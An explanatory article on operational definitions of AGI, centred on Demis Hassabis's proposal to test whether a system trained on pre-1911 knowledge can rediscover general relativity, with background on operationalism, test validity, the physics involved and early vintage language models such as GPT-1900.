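# Operational definitions of AGI: the pre-1911 physics test, the Turing test, and why people still disagree

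## What is an operational definition of AGI, and why would anyone want one?

Artificial general intelligence (AGI) is, roughly, a computer system that matches people across most or all cognitive tasks. There is no more precise definition that everyone accepts, and researchers, companies and forecasters often mean different things by the term. One proposed remedy is an operational definition, which replaces the question "is this system generally intelligent?" with a procedure whose outcome decides whether the term applies. The best-known example is Alan Turing's imitation game of 1950, in which a judge converses by text and tries to tell a machine from a person. A more recent one comes from Demis Hassabis, the head of Google DeepMind, who proposes training a system only on what people knew by 1911 and seeing whether it arrives at general relativity, Einstein's theory of gravity.

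### Where the term came from

*Nanotechnology and International Security*, a 1997 paper by the Maryland researcher Mark Gubrud, contains the earliest known use of the phrase "artificial general intelligence". Gubrud warned that self-replicating molecular factories and advanced AI could make any armed peace between rival powers unstable. By "advanced artificial general intelligence" he meant systems that equal or exceed the human brain in complexity and speed, that can gather general knowledge and reason with it, and that can replace a human mind almost anywhere in industry or the military, such as in running a mine, flying an aircraft or planning a battle. They need not copy the brain or be "conscious". He didn't require either because he was worried about an arms race, where what matters is whether the machine can do the job. Gubrud also expected real systems to evolve through unexpected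 forms and bypass human equivalence, which is a problem for any definition based on matching people.

Gubrud's paper did not spread the term. The AI researcher Ben Goertzel claims credit for spreading it, but not for coining it. In *Who coined the term “AGI”?*, Goertzel (2011) recalls that in about 2002 he and Cassio Pennachin were editing a book on AI with broad abilities at the human level and beyond. He thought their working title, "Real AI", was too controversial, so he emailed friends to ask for alternatives. Shane Legg, who had once worked for him and later co-founded DeepMind, suggested "Artificial General Intelligence". Goertzel did not love it, but he preferred it to the other suggestions. He learned some years later that Gubrud had used the term first.

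The editors wanted a term that contrasted with programs that do one thing well. Goertzel gives two reasons for avoiding the existing label "strong AI". Its natural opposite is "weak AI", an odd name for something like Deep Blue, the IBM computer that beat the world chess champion in 1997. Philosophers also already used "strong AI" for a thesis, named by John Searle, that a system which behaves as if it has a mind really has one. "AGI" avoided that question and also echoed the "g factor", the general intelligence that IQ tests are supposed to measure.

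Goertzel acknowledged weaknesses in his label. He noted that no real system will ever be completely general, since each will handle some kinds of problem better than others. He also pointed out that Legg and Marcus Hutter had collected more than seventy definitions of "intelligence" from the scientific literature.

Later authors have not closed the gap. *How Far Are We From AGI* (Feng, Jin and colleagues, 2024) reports that people use the term for a system at least as capable as a human at most tasks, which leaves open which human, and which tasks count towards "most". The survey's abstract describes AGI as carrying out diverse real-world tasks with an efficiency and effectiveness comparable to human intelligence. A machine that did most jobs as well as a person but at a hundred times the cost would fit the first description but arguably not the second, and the term itself gives no reason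 to prefer either.

### Bridgman's operations

The idea of settling such questions by procedure comes from physics. Percy Bridgman, a Harvard physicist who won the Nobel Prize in 1946, produced pressures nearly a hundred times higher than anyone before him. At those pressures every existing gauge broke down. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Operationalism* (2009), he had to invent new measures each time he broke his own record, and had reason to wonder what "pressure" meant where nobody could measure it.

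His other prompt was Einstein's special theory of relativity of 1905. A person standing next to two lamps can see whether they flash together. If the lamps are far apart, no one can check this directly, so Einstein proposed sending a light beam from each event to the point midway between them and calling the events simultaneous if the beams arrive at the same time. Bridgman argued that until someone specifies an operation like this, "at the same time" has no fixed meaning for distant events. Physicists had used the phrase for centuries without noticing this problem, and Newton had declined to define time because he thought everybody knew what it was.

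Bridgman summed up the lesson in *The Logic of Modern Physics* (1927): "we mean by any concept nothing more than a set of operations". Surveyors measure the length of a field with a rod, while astronomers measure the distance to the moon by timing light there and back, so for Bridgman these are strictly two concepts. Scientists may use one name for both if the two methods give the same number wherever both can be applied, but he thought this agreement justified the shared name only on practical grounds. By his standard, the imitation game and the 1911 proposal would define two different things, and calling both "AGI" would require evidence that they give the same result for the same systems.

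Operational definitions are attractive in arguments about AI for the same reason they attracted Bridgman. He worried most about people using words in new situations without checking whether the old ways of applying them still work; "our verbal machinery has no built-in cutoff", he wrote. People learned to apply "intelligent" to one another over lifetimes of shared experience, and now apply it to software. A stated procedure at least makes this extension visible. It also makes predictions testable. The philosopher Karl Popper measured the content of a theory by how many states of the world it rules out. By that measure, "AGI will exist by 2030" has little content if the person predicting it can decide afterwards what counts as AGI, while "A system will pass this test, under these rules, by 2030" has much more.

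### The thermometer and what it leaves out

Temperature shows both the appeal of an operational definition and the usual objection to it. You can measure the temperature of a pan of water by putting a mercury thermometer in it, waiting for the column to stop moving, and reading the number. People who disagree about what heat is can still agree on the reading, and that is enough for cooks and nurses. The objection is that the reading doesn't explain what heat is.

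If temperature were simply the thermometer's reading, nobody could ask whether the thermometer was accurate, because its reading would be right by definition. The philosopher Donald Gillies objected to the most extreme form of operationalism on these grounds, since a method is automatically valid if the concept is nothing more than what the method defines. But people do find faulty thermometers, so they must mean something more by temperature than a thermometer's reading.

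An eighteenth-century case shows where the extra meaning comes from. The English potter Josiah Wedgwood wanted to measure the heat of his kilns, which were hot enough to vaporise mercury and melt glass. He noticed that clay shrinks at very high temperatures and built a scale on the shrinkage, with zero at red heat. In Bridgman's terms, he had created a new concept and could have stopped there. But other people wanted to know what his readings were in ordinary degrees, so he linked the clay scale to the mercury scale using a third scale, based on the expansion of silver, that overlapped with both. The conversion put his air-furnace at 21,877°F.

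The chemist John Frederic Daniell rejected the high temperatures given by Wedgwood's scale, using what anyone who worked with furnaces knew. Silver, for instance, melts very soon after it reaches a bright red heat, and melting it takes far less fuel and draught than Wedgwood's temperature implied. People already connected temperature with fire, fuel and melting metal, and knew enough about those connections to discredit a measuring procedure. They can discredit a test of intelligence in the same way. If a system passes the test but can't do things that people expect of any intelligent being, many will reasonably conclude that the test was poor.

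In 1938 Bridgman conceded that his slogan was "obviously going too far when taken out of context". He also had trouble with theories whose central ideas relate to measurement only indirectly. He doubted that the curvature of space-time was close enough to physical experience to serve as an ultimate explanation, and in 1949 he accused Einstein of abandoning in general relativity the discipline he had taught everyone in special relativity. Einstein answered that a physical theory does not need an operational test for each of its assertions. General relativity, which Hassabis would have a machine rediscover, was suspect by the strictest operational standard.

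A more modest version of the idea survived in psychology. Edward Tolman, who studied problem-solving in rats, operationalised hunger as time since last feeding. He did not deny that hunger is a feeling, but he needed something he could set and record. According to the philosopher Uljana Feest, psychologists who worked this way were giving a word a partial and provisional definition by naming the signs they would accept. It is sensible to treat a proposed test for AGI the same way, although people who announce that a machine has passed one tend to leave out that the definition is provisional.

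### Definitions, tests and two kinds of error

A definition fixes what a word means, whereas a test is a way to find out whether the word applies, and it can be wrong. Philosophers of measurement disagree along similar lines. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Measurement in Science* explains that operationalists think measuring operations shape the meaning of a quantity term, while realists think measurement estimates a property that exists independently of it. The difference matters when a system passes an AGI test and a critic objects that it understands nothing. If "AGI" means passing the test, the system is AGI and the critic is rejecting the definition. If passing is only evidence of AGI, the critic may have found a mistake in the test.

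Tests also differ in what their proposers claim for them. Anything that meets a *sufficient* condition for a quality has that quality. Winning a motor rally is more or less sufficient to show that someone can control a car, but we learn almost nothing from a loss, because most competent drivers will never win one. A *necessary* condition is one that everything with the quality meets. Being able to read a road sign from a reasonable distance is necessary for driving safely, but plenty of people with excellent eyesight drive badly. Only a test that is both necessary and sufficient sorts every case correctly, and anyone who proposes an operational definition in the strict sense has to claim that it is both.

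Each claim has its own kind of counterexample. A *false pass* is a system that passes the test without having the quality, and a single one shows that the test is not sufficient. A *false fail* is a system that has the quality but fails the test, which shows that the test is not necessary.

An ordinary driving test produces both errors. It is meant to measure something like safe driving over many years, including at night and in rain, but the examiner watches well under an hour of driving. A learner who has memorised the streets around the test centre may pass and then drive badly at an unfamiliar junction. A careful driver with twenty years' experience may fail because she is nervous and stalls twice. Making the test harder usually reduces false passes, but then more good drivers fail.

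Psychologists call this issue *construct validity*, the degree to which a test measures the quality it is meant to measure. The construct is that quality, such as intelligence or anxiety, which nobody can observe directly. *Construct Validity in Psychological Tests* (Cronbach and Meehl, 1955) set out the idea after a committee of the American Psychological Association had spent four years working out what to investigate before publishing a test. Since no one can compare a score directly with the construct, the evidence for a test has to be indirect. For a driving test, one would check whether people who pass have fewer accidents than people who fail, whether scores improve with practice, and whether two examiners agree about the same candidate.

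A test that is valid for one population may not be valid for another. A driving examiner never checks whether the candidate can tell a child from a plastic bag, because anyone who can park a car and obey a traffic light can do that too. The test works because human abilities tend to occur together, so the examiner can infer a lot about the rest from a short sample. A machine's abilities may not occur together in the same way. It might park perfectly and still brake for a plastic bag. Passing the same test would then be much weaker evidence of driving ability, because the test relies on an unstated assumption about people. Every test that treats a human achievement as the mark of intelligence in machines relies on some assumption of this kind.

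### How a language model learns, and how a test leaks

People now apply such tests mostly to large language models, which are neural networks that learn from text. Software first cuts a vast collection of writing into tokens (words or pieces of words). Given a stretch of this text, the model assigns a probability to each possible next token. If it gave the token that actually follows a probability *p*, the penalty is −log *p*, which is close to zero when *p* is near 1 and grows as *p* shrinks. The training program then slightly adjusts the model's internal numbers, often many billions of them, to lower the penalty. After an enormous number of these steps, the model can continue almost any text plausibly and has learned much of what the text contains. Post-training then teaches it to follow instructions or to give answers that earn rewards.

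A model's *knowledge cutoff* is the date after which nothing in its training data was written. A model with a search engine can still look up later information. For a historical test, the cutoff must also apply to post-training, because the example answers used there contain knowledge, and someone living today may have written them.

*Contamination* is material in training, prompting or grading that gives away what the test is meant to find out. In the simplest case, an exam's questions and answers were on a web page that went into the training data, so a high score may reflect memory alone. The wording of a question can also steer the model towards the expected answer, and a grader who knows that answer can read it into a vague reply. Contamination mostly produces false passes, as the memorised route does for the learner driver. A driving examiner can choose a different street, but contamination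 is harder to catch because a modern training set can run to trillions of words and no one has read it all.

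## What does the pre-1911 physics test ask a system to do?

On 17 February 2026, at the Indian Institute of Science (IISc) in Bengaluru, the moderator of a talk asked Demis Hassabis what a system would have to do before he would call it AGI. According to IISc's transcript, *Fireside Chat* (2026), he suggested something like "training an AI system with a knowledge cutoff of say 1911" and then seeing whether it could come up with general relativity, as Einstein did in 1915. (The transcript has "1950" instead of 1915, which is plainly a slip.) He thought this would be a true test of "a full AGI system" and that systems at the time clearly could not pass it.

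He said little more about it and did not specify what to ask the system or who would decide whether its answer was general relativity. Other researchers had already written a procedure for a different purpose that fills many of these gaps.

### The occasion and the definition

News reports disagree about where Hassabis made the proposal, because he made it twice in two days. The Asia Business Daily's *DeepMind CEO* (2026) places something close to the Bengaluru wording at the India AI Impact Summit, held in New Delhi from 16 to 20 February. The News International's *New AGI benchmark* (2026) mentions only a "panel discussion", but it repeats the "1950" slip, so its quotation almost certainly comes from Bengaluru. Hassabis also raised the test at the summit, in milder words. Business Chief's *DeepMind CEO* quotes him there calling it "a good test for AGI". HotNews' *Șeful diviziei DeepMind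 de la Google estimează când va atinge AI capacitatea* (2026), a Romanian report based on news agencies, dates his summit remarks to Wednesday, 18 February. NDTV's *AI Can Win Math Gold But Miss Easy Sums, Says Demis Hassabis* covers his summit appearance but doesn't mention the test.

The Asia Business Daily and The News International also report him saying that a system that passes would be AGI, but the Bengaluru transcript has no such sentence. The added sentence turns a test he would like to see into a sufficient condition for AGI. It also doesn't fit his own definition of AGI, which he says has never changed. He defines it as a system that can exhibit "all the cognitive capabilities that humans can", and in a stage interview in Davos he added, "And I mean all", according to heise online's *Google DeepMind CEO*. He uses people as the standard because the human brain is the only known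 general intelligence.

A single physics problem can't establish all of that. Hassabis complains that current systems win gold medals at the International Mathematical Olympiad but still get elementary problems wrong when they are worded differently. A system that rederived general relativity but still made such mistakes would pass his test without meeting his definition of AGI.

Hassabis is more careful in a published interview with his Google colleague James Manyika, *AI as the Ultimate Tool for Science* (Hassabis and Manyika, 2026). He says any candidate for AGI should be capable of intuitive leaps of discovery, and gives the physics test as an example of how to check for them. Manyika asks whether he would rely on a battery of tests or on some unmistakable spark, and Hassabis wants both. He would need to see several inventions, such as new physics or a conjecture that mathematicians find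 deeply meaningful, before he even considered a system a candidate. An exhaustive search for gaps in its abilities would follow.

Whether passing the test is necessary for AGI depends on what "humans" means in the definition. Hardly any individual human could have produced general relativity. Hassabis means the species, since he says we won't know that a system is fully general until it can do everything we know the brain's architecture can do, including the work of history's great artists, scientists and philosophers. NewsNowGr's *Το Τεστ του Αϊνστάιν στην Τεχνητή Νοημοσύνη* reports Elon Musk's objection that passing the test would show superintelligence instead.

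Hassabis concedes that any finite system has to specialise to some degree, and says the key thing about the brain is its potential to learn almost anything. An ordinary physics graduate may have this potential and never discover anything. A system like that would fail the 1911 test, which measures only what a system produces.

### Earlier versions

Hassabis had been making the same point for at least a year. In an interview published in January 2025 (Kantrowitz, 2025, *Google DeepMind CEO Demis Hassabis*), he said his benchmark for AGI had always been whether a system could invent its own scientific hypotheses. His programs could play the board game Go at world-champion level, but he asked whether one could have invented Go, or come up with relativity from the information Einstein had. He gave no cutoff date then.

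At the All-In Summit in September 2025, according to the transcript in The Singju Post's *AI, Creativity, and a Golden Age of Science* (2025), he first suggested giving a modern system a knowledge cutoff of 1901 and seeing whether it could arrive at special relativity, which Einstein published in 1905. In the interview with Manyika, the cutoff is 1910 and the target is general relativity. By February 2026, the cutoff was 1911. These tests are quite different. Special relativity needs only school algebra once someone has the idea, while general relativity needs mathematics that most physicists of the time had never studied. But with a cutoff of 1910 or 1911, the system's training data would include special relativity and Einstein's first ideas about gravity.

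Throughout his remarks, Hassabis has contrasted inventing Go with what his own program, AlphaGo, did. In 2016 AlphaGo beat the champion Lee Sedol, and no strong human player would have expected its 37th move in the second game. Hassabis counts this as a new strategy within a game that someone else devised. But nobody knows how to score "invent a game as elegant as Go" as a test, whereas general relativity makes predictions that astronomers can check with telescopes.

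Thomas Wolf, a co-founder of the AI company Hugging Face, made a similar argument in March 2025. *The Einstein AI model* responds to a forecast by Dario Amodei, the head of the AI company Anthropic, that AI would compress a century of discoveries into five or ten years. Wolf expected "a country of yes-men on servers" instead. He had been an excellent student who could anticipate his teachers' thinking and predict exam questions, but as a doctoral student he was shocked to find that he was a mediocre researcher. He could not come up with anything that was not already in a book, and he found it hard to doubt what he had learned. He thinks people wrongly picture Einstein as a scaled-up top student. The decisive step in special relativity, he argues, was to assume that everyone measures the same speed of light, which went against all common sense.

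This is why he objects to AI benchmarks. The hard ones, such as Humanity's Last Exam and FrontierMath, consist of difficult questions with definite, known answers, the kind he was good at answering. He sees even AlphaGo's move 37 as a straight-A answer to a problem that the rules of Go had already defined. He would rather test whether a model can challenge its training data or ask an unobvious question that opens a new line of research. Nolan (2025), in *AI is more likely to create a generation of ‘yes-men on servers’*, reported him making the same case that June.

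In a postscript, Wolf suggests testing a model on a recent discovery that it can't know about yet. This is more practical than Hassabis's version in that nobody has to train a model on old books. But the tester can use only discoveries made after the model's cutoff, and by Wolf's count a real paradigm shift comes only once or twice a year. Wolf also asks for more than Hassabis does. He wants the model to start asking the right questions, whereas "come up with general relativity" can mean answering a question that a person has set.

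### The protocol, step by step

The most detailed version comes from outside the AI companies, and its name is older than Hassabis's remarks in India. Benrimoh, Mikus and Rosenfeld (2025), in *The Einstein Test*, a preprint of January 2025, asked whether a machine with only the data available before a great discovery could make that discovery itself. They called this the "Einstein Test of SI Candidacy" and presented it as a test of whether a system is a candidate for superintelligence. In May 2026 the three published a shorter version with two computer scientists in the magazine *Communications of the ACM*. They present this version, the ACM protocol, only as a test of whether an AI can generate transformative science. Essentially the same procedure has therefore been described as a test for AGI, for candidacy for superintelligence and for scientific creativity.

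The developers first hand over their system's architecture, its specification and their training plan. Only after that does a committee of experts pick a historical breakthrough that the developers haven't seen. This order matters because a team that knew the target could shape the system around it, perhaps without meaning to. General relativity is a poor choice by this standard because Hassabis has announced it publicly. A team preparing for his test could quietly favour training examples about geometry and free fall.

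Benrimoh and colleagues exclude discoveries that came mostly from luck, such as penicillin, or from exhaustive search, in which they include the periodic table. They prefer physics and mathematics, where one can prove that two differently worded answers are equivalent. To qualify, a discovery also needs a clear before and after, so that the committee can say what people knew just before it.

The committee next assembles a dataset of everything available up to the breakthrough and nothing from after it. The system trains on this dataset and can consult it during the test. This gives it one advantage over Einstein, since no person could have read all the physics in print in 1911. The preprint also allows real or simulated sensory data, because human scientists learn from their senses too. It is an open question whether anyone can assemble such a dataset without including later material. Spektrum's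 *Grenzen des maschinellen Entdeckens* reports that researchers have begun testing language models trained only on historical knowledge.

Someone then has to tell the system what to work on. The guidance should describe the problems that scientists of the period faced without pointing to the solution, and the preprint adds that the system should not even get the impression that a specific answer exists. To illustrate this with special relativity, both versions suggest asking the system to explain time dilation, the slowing of moving clocks. That example breaks their own rule because it reveals Einstein's main step. Physicists in 1904 had equations containing a modified time, but they treated it as a calculating device and were not looking for an explanation of slow clocks. Einstein's step was to say that moving clocks really do run slow.

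General relativity raises the same difficulty. "Why does Mercury's orbit drift?" would be fair, since astronomers had been asking it for fifty years. "How can gravity be made consistent with special relativity?" is also a question from the period. "How can the principle of relativity be extended to accelerated motion?" was Einstein's question, and posing it gives the system a large part of the theory. Hassabis says that asking the right question is the hardest part of science. If the committee supplies the question, the system skips the work that he and Wolf most want to see.

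During the test, a team of experts acts as a research assistant. The team supplies the result of any experiment the system asks about, if people at the time had done it or could have done it. If an experiment was beyond the techniques of the period, the system may propose its own apparatus, and under the ACM protocol the team must then have the experiment carried out. The preprint would let the team refuse a request that costs far more than the original discovery did.

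This rule would apparently let a system working on gravity request and receive a measurement that Einstein did not have when he finished his theory. Astronomers in 1911 had the equipment to photograph stars near the Sun during an eclipse and measure how far the Sun's gravity bent their light. Expeditions tried in 1912 and 1914 but failed because of rain and then war. The result would rule out most of the theories that competed with Einstein's.

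The run ends when the system claims success, asserts a wrong answer, or declares that it can't solve the problem. The committee then checks the answer against the historical breakthrough. To pass, the answer has to be "formally equivalent" to the original or go beyond it. Presumably, two theories are formally equivalent if each can be translated into the other and they make the same predictions for every situation.

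The ACM protocol sets no limit on time or computing, and no number of breakthroughs that a system must reproduce to pass overall. In the preprint, Benrimoh and colleagues thought that reproducing one would be remarkable and five or ten extraordinary. They also wrote that a failure would not rule out superintelligence, because an AI that needs a lot of data might fail with the data available in 1905 but succeed with the much larger amount available now.

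### What physicists knew by 1911

A system with this cutoff would start with special relativity. Einstein built it in 1905 on two assumptions: the laws of physics are the same for everyone moving at constant velocity, and everyone measures the same speed of light, *c*. From these it follows that two observers in relative motion disagree about times and lengths. In 1908 the mathematician Hermann Minkowski showed that they still agree on a certain combination of the two. For two nearby events separated by a time *dt* and by distances *dx*, *dy* and *dz*, the quantity

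ds² = c²dt² − dx² − dy² − dz²

comes out the same for all of them. Minkowski treated space and time as one four-dimensional whole, spacetime, with this formula as its version of Pythagoras's theorem.

Newton's law of gravity conflicted with special relativity. In Newton's theory, the Sun's pull on the Earth at any instant depends on where the Sun is at that same instant, but in special relativity, observers can disagree about which events happen at the same instant. Physicists knew this was a problem, and Henri Poincaré had already proposed laws in which gravity travels at the speed of light.

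The second clue was that an object's inertial mass, which makes it hard to push, always equals its gravitational mass, which gravity pulls on. This is why a hammer and a coin dropped together land together. Everyone knew the two were equal, and hardly anyone found it suspicious, although Newton's theory offers no reason for it. Zahavy (2026), in *LLMs can't jump*, a Google DeepMind position paper that uses general relativity as its case study, says experimenters had confirmed the equality to one part in a billion.

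Einstein proposed a reason in 1907, now known as the equivalence principle. Someone falling from a roof does not feel their own weight. Someone in a closed rocket accelerating through empty space feels pressed to the floor, and everything they let go of "falls" at the same rate because the floor is coming up to meet it. Einstein assumed that no experiment inside a small closed room can distinguish this acceleration from gravity. While a beam of light crosses the accelerating rocket, the floor rises, so the passenger sees the beam curve downwards. Gravity must therefore bend light. By a similar argument, clocks run more slowly lower down in a gravitational field.

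The dataset would also contain an unexplained discrepancy in Mercury's orbit. The planet's perihelion, the point where it comes closest to the Sun, moves around the Sun by about 575 arcseconds a century relative to the stars (an arcsecond is 1/3600 of a degree). The pull of the other planets explains about 532 of them, but nobody could account for the remaining 43. Some astronomers attributed them to an unseen planet, Vulcan, but searches failed to find it. Others attributed them to dust near the Sun. In 1894 Asaph Hall pointed out that the predicted motion would match the observations if gravity weakened with distance to the power 2.00000016 instead of exactly 2.

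The exact cutoff determines whether the system can read Einstein's 1911 paper, which calculated that the Sun's gravity would bend a ray of light grazing it by 0.83 arcseconds and asked astronomers to look for the effect. A cutoff at the end of 1911 would include the paper, but an earlier one would not. Hassabis's "say 1911" could mean either, though in his interview with Manyika he said 1910, which excludes it. The choice matters less than it may seem, because Einstein's 1907 article had already said that gravity bends light and slows clocks. With either cutoff, the system can read one of Einstein's two or three most original ideas in his own words. Only the 1901 version of the test would exclude all of them.

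### What Einstein added

The equivalence principle describes what happens in a small room. Einstein needed another eight years to get from it to a theory of how the Sun holds the planets in orbit.

A puzzle about a spinning disc suggested that Euclid's geometry might fail wherever there is gravity. By special relativity, a ruler laid along the moving rim shrinks while a ruler laid across the disc does not. Someone on the disc who measures its circumference and diameter therefore gets a ratio larger than π, which Euclid's geometry does not allow. The rim is accelerating, and the equivalence principle closely relates acceleration to gravity, so gravity might have the same effect.

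In 1912 Einstein took this problem to Marcel Grossmann, a mathematician and a friend from his student days. Grossmann found what he needed in the work of Bernhard Riemann, who in 1854 had worked out how to describe curved spaces of any number of dimensions. Riemann's method lets the formula for distance vary from place to place. Applied to spacetime, it replaces Minkowski's formula with

ds² = Σ g_μν dx_μ dx_ν,

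where the sum runs over time and the three directions in space. The *g*'s are ten independent numbers at every point, together called the metric. They take over the job of Newton's single gravitational potential. A planet going round the Sun feels no force in this picture. It follows the straightest path that the curved spacetime allows, and as the path doesn't depend on what the planet is made of, the equality of the two kinds of mass stops being a coincidence.

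All of this mathematics was in print by 1901, so a machine with a 1911 cutoff would have had access to both the mathematics and the physics. The machine would have to come up with the idea of using them together.

What remained was to find the law by which matter determines the metric. Einstein and Grossmann published an attempt in 1913. They had considered equations very close to the right ones and rejected them, because they wrongly believed that those could not reproduce Newton's law when gravity is weak. The equations they chose held only in a restricted set of coordinate systems, which defeated much of the purpose. Einstein defended them for more than two years, then dropped them in the autumn of 1915 and presented four papers to the Prussian Academy on successive Thursdays in November. The last, on 25 November, contains the field equations of general relativity. In modern notation they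 read

R_μν − ½ g_μν R = (8πG/c⁴) T_μν.

The left side describes how spacetime curves at a point, and the right side describes the energy, momentum and pressure of the matter there. *G* is Newton's gravitational constant.

Zahavy uses this history to argue that today's language models could not have developed Einstein's theory. He separates three kinds of reasoning: deduction, which applies a known rule; induction, which draws a rule from many cases; and abduction, which invents an explanation for something surprising. Einstein had too little data for induction because Newton's theory fitted nearly everything, and nobody can deduce a theory's starting assumptions. Zahavy concludes that a language model might well derive the consequences of Einstein's premises but is "structurally incapable" of coming up with them.

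The first part of this is persuasive. A program that looked for the simplest rule behind the astronomical data of 1911 would have had little reason to go beyond Newton, or at most Hall's adjusted exponent. The conclusion about language models is much weaker, because it rests on a reconstruction of how Einstein worked, not an experiment with a model. It also fits the 1911 test badly, because the system in that test reads physicists' arguments as well as their data. Those arguments include the equivalence principle, so the system doesn't have to make that leap itself.

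### The numbers that would score an answer

Benrimoh and colleagues suggest that some versions of the test could give partial marks based on how closely a system predicts a measured quantity, such as an orbit. Two quantities from general relativity are obvious candidates for this kind of marking.

The first is the bending of starlight. For light that passes a mass *M* at a closest distance *R*, general relativity gives an angle of

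4GM/(c²R).

For the Sun, GM/c² is 1.477 kilometres and the radius *R* is about 695,700 kilometres, so the angle 4GM/(c²*R*) is 8.49 millionths of a radian. A radian is 206,265 arcseconds, which makes the angle 1.75 arcseconds.

Einstein's 1911 theory gives 2GM/(c²R), exactly half the value from general relativity. This is 0.88 arcseconds with modern values; Einstein got 0.83 from the figures he used. The 1911 theory included only the effect of gravity on time. In general relativity the Sun also curves space, which bends the light by the same amount again. The factor of two is therefore a good diagnostic, because a system that has understood the equivalence principle but not the curvature of space will get half the right answer. However, a system could also get roughly half by copying Johann von Soldner, whose 1804 paper calculated 0.84 arcseconds from Newton's theory by treating light as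 a stream of fast particles.

Mercury supplies the second number. In general relativity the equation for a planet's orbit has one more term than in Newton's theory, and because of it the ellipse turns a little on each circuit. The angle per orbit is

6πGM/(c²a(1 − e²)),

where *a* is half the length of the ellipse and *e* measures how far the ellipse departs from a circle. For Mercury *a* is 57.9 million kilometres and *e* is 0.206, which gives about half a millionth of a radian, or 0.1035 arcseconds. Mercury completes 415 orbits in a century, and 415 times 0.1035 is 43.

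Producing the 1.75 arcseconds without asking for the eclipse measurement would be much stronger evidence of discovery than producing the 43. The 43 arcseconds are in the training data, so a system can fit a formula to them. Hall chose his exponent to match them exactly, and by 1903 studies of the Moon's motion had ruled it out. Einstein's formula is better evidence because it gives 43 from *G*, *c*, the Sun's mass and Mercury's orbit, with nothing to adjust. The 1.75 arcseconds did not appear in any publication before November 1915, so the system could not have fitted a formula to them.

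A system could get both numbers right without having equations equivalent to general relativity. Einstein did so himself on 18 November 1915, when he announced 43 arcseconds for Mercury and the doubled light deflection a week before he had the final equations. His equations at the time agreed with the final ones in empty space, which is all that the calculations need, but were wrong inside ordinary matter. A committee that scored only the predictions would have passed him before he corrected them.

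A grader who compared formulas line by line could also fail a correct answer. In the same month, the mathematician David Hilbert, who had heard Einstein lecture that summer, approached the equations by requiring a single quantity to be stationary, and his formulation looks nothing like Einstein's. In 1917 Einstein added a term, the cosmological constant, which is far too small to affect Mercury's orbit. An answer that included it from the start would presumably count as going beyond Einstein's original equations.

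### How would Nordström's theory score?

The hardest case for a grader is a good theory that turned out to be false. One example is the theory of gravity that the Finnish physicist Gunnar Nordström published in 1912 and improved in 1913. It agrees with special relativity, predicts that all bodies fall alike, and correctly predicts how gravity slows clocks. In 1914 Einstein and Adriaan Fokker showed that it describes gravity as curved spacetime, as general relativity does. It is far simpler than general relativity because it uses one number at each point instead of ten.

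That single number stretches Minkowski's formula by the same factor in time and in space:

ds² = φ²(c²dt² − dx² − dy² − dz²).

Light always travels so that ds² is zero, and multiplying zero by φ² still gives zero. The theory therefore predicts that the Sun does not bend light from a distant star. It also predicts that Mercury's perihelion moves backwards by about 7 arcseconds a century. The table compares this with the other theories, using modern values for the Sun.

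| Theory | Mercury's extra advance per century | Bending of light at the Sun's edge |
|---|---|---|
| Newton, with light as falling particles | 0″ | 0.88″ |
| Newton with Hall's exponent, 1894 | 43″ (fitted) | 0.88″ |
| Einstein and Grossmann, 1913 | 18″ | 0.88″ |
| Nordström, 1913 | −7″ | 0″ |
| Einstein, November 1915 | 43″ | 1.75″ |

A system with a 1911 cutoff that produced Nordström's theory would fail under the ACM protocol, because the theory is not equivalent to general relativity and does not go beyond it. Partial marks for accurate predictions would put it below a system that simply returned Newton's theory. Nordström's prediction for Mercury's orbit is off by 50 arcseconds per century, compared with 43 for Newton's, and his prediction for the bending of light is also worse. Yet anyone who watched a machine derive a consistent relativistic theory of gravity from the physics of 1911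 would rightly be astonished.

The machine also could not easily have known that Nordström's theory was wrong. In 1913 nobody had measured the bending of light. Mercury's orbit counted against the theory, but it also counted against Newton's, and physicists had for decades blamed that discrepancy on unseen matter. On the evidence available then, Nordström's theory was a serious contender, and many physicists found it more natural than Einstein's. If the test is supposed to detect the ability to make a scientific leap, as Hassabis says, then failing this system would be a false negative.

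A committee could deal with this by judging an answer against the evidence the system had and giving separate credit for a new theory that is consistent and testable. That would be fairer, but the test would lose the clear yes-or-no outcome that the ACM protocol offers as its advantage over other tests, because experts would have to agree on how good a wrong theory is. Without such an allowance, the stopping rule is severe. It ends the run as soon as a system asserts an incorrect answer, so Einstein would have failed in 1913, when he and Grossmann published the wrong equations.

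## Can the test be run, and what happened when people tried?

Nobody has yet run the test in the form Hassabis describes or under the ACM protocol. Several groups have built *vintage language models*, trained from scratch only on text from before a historical date, and one developer, Michael Hla, has questioned such a model about physics developed after its cutoff date. These models are tiny by today's standards, so their failures are weak evidence about what a large one could do. But building them has revealed difficulties in running the test, some of which more money alone would not solve.

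### GPT-1900

Hla released GPT-1900 in April 2026. It has 3.3 billion parameters (the adjustable numbers inside the network) and a training cutoff of 1900, which suits the version of the test that asks for special relativity. He trained it on about 22 billion tokens of old text, including physics texts, and used filters to keep out later text.

A model at this stage only continues text. Popular Science's *This AI thinks it's the 1800s* describes a similar one that, given the words "It was the year of our Lord 1834", continued with a protest in the streets of London and the policies of Lord Palmerston, who was then foreign secretary. Such a model is not much use in a physics exam, since it may follow a question with more questions. To make it answer, a developer needs example answers. Nobody in the nineteenth century wrote any for a machine, so Hla had a modern model write them. He then used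 reinforcement learning, in which his model produced answers, a modern model scored them, and training made answers like the high-scoring ones more likely.

In his physics prompts, he listed the assumptions of classical physics and asked which of them was wrong. The ACM protocol forbids guidance that points to the solution, so no answer to such a prompt could count as a pass. The prompt reveals that an accepted assumption is false, which Einstein had to decide for himself, and it narrows the search to a short list. If the list had five items, a model choosing at random would reject absolute time one time in five. It would still have to work out what replaces absolute time, including how much a moving clock slows down.

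The judge is a less obvious problem. If the judge is a modern model, it has learned how physics turned out. If it gives higher marks to answers that resemble twentieth-century physics, training will push GPT-1900 towards those answers, even if GPT-1900 has seen no text printed after 1900. This may happen unintentionally, even with a judge that only prefers answers that "make sense", because relativity makes sense to a modern model.

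Other researchers have found that GPT-1900 has little general ability. In *A Language Model from 1913*, Luo, Shinnick and colleagues (2026) tested several vintage models on ARC, a set of multiple-choice questions on grade-school science. On the harder set, where guessing gets about 25%, GPT-1900 scored 23.9% before its instruction training. It scored 36.7% on the easier set. A system that does no better than guessing on hard grade-school questions is very unlikely to have reasoned its way from the physics of 1900 to the relativity of time. The prompt and the reward are better explanations for any striking sentence about light or clocks in its output.

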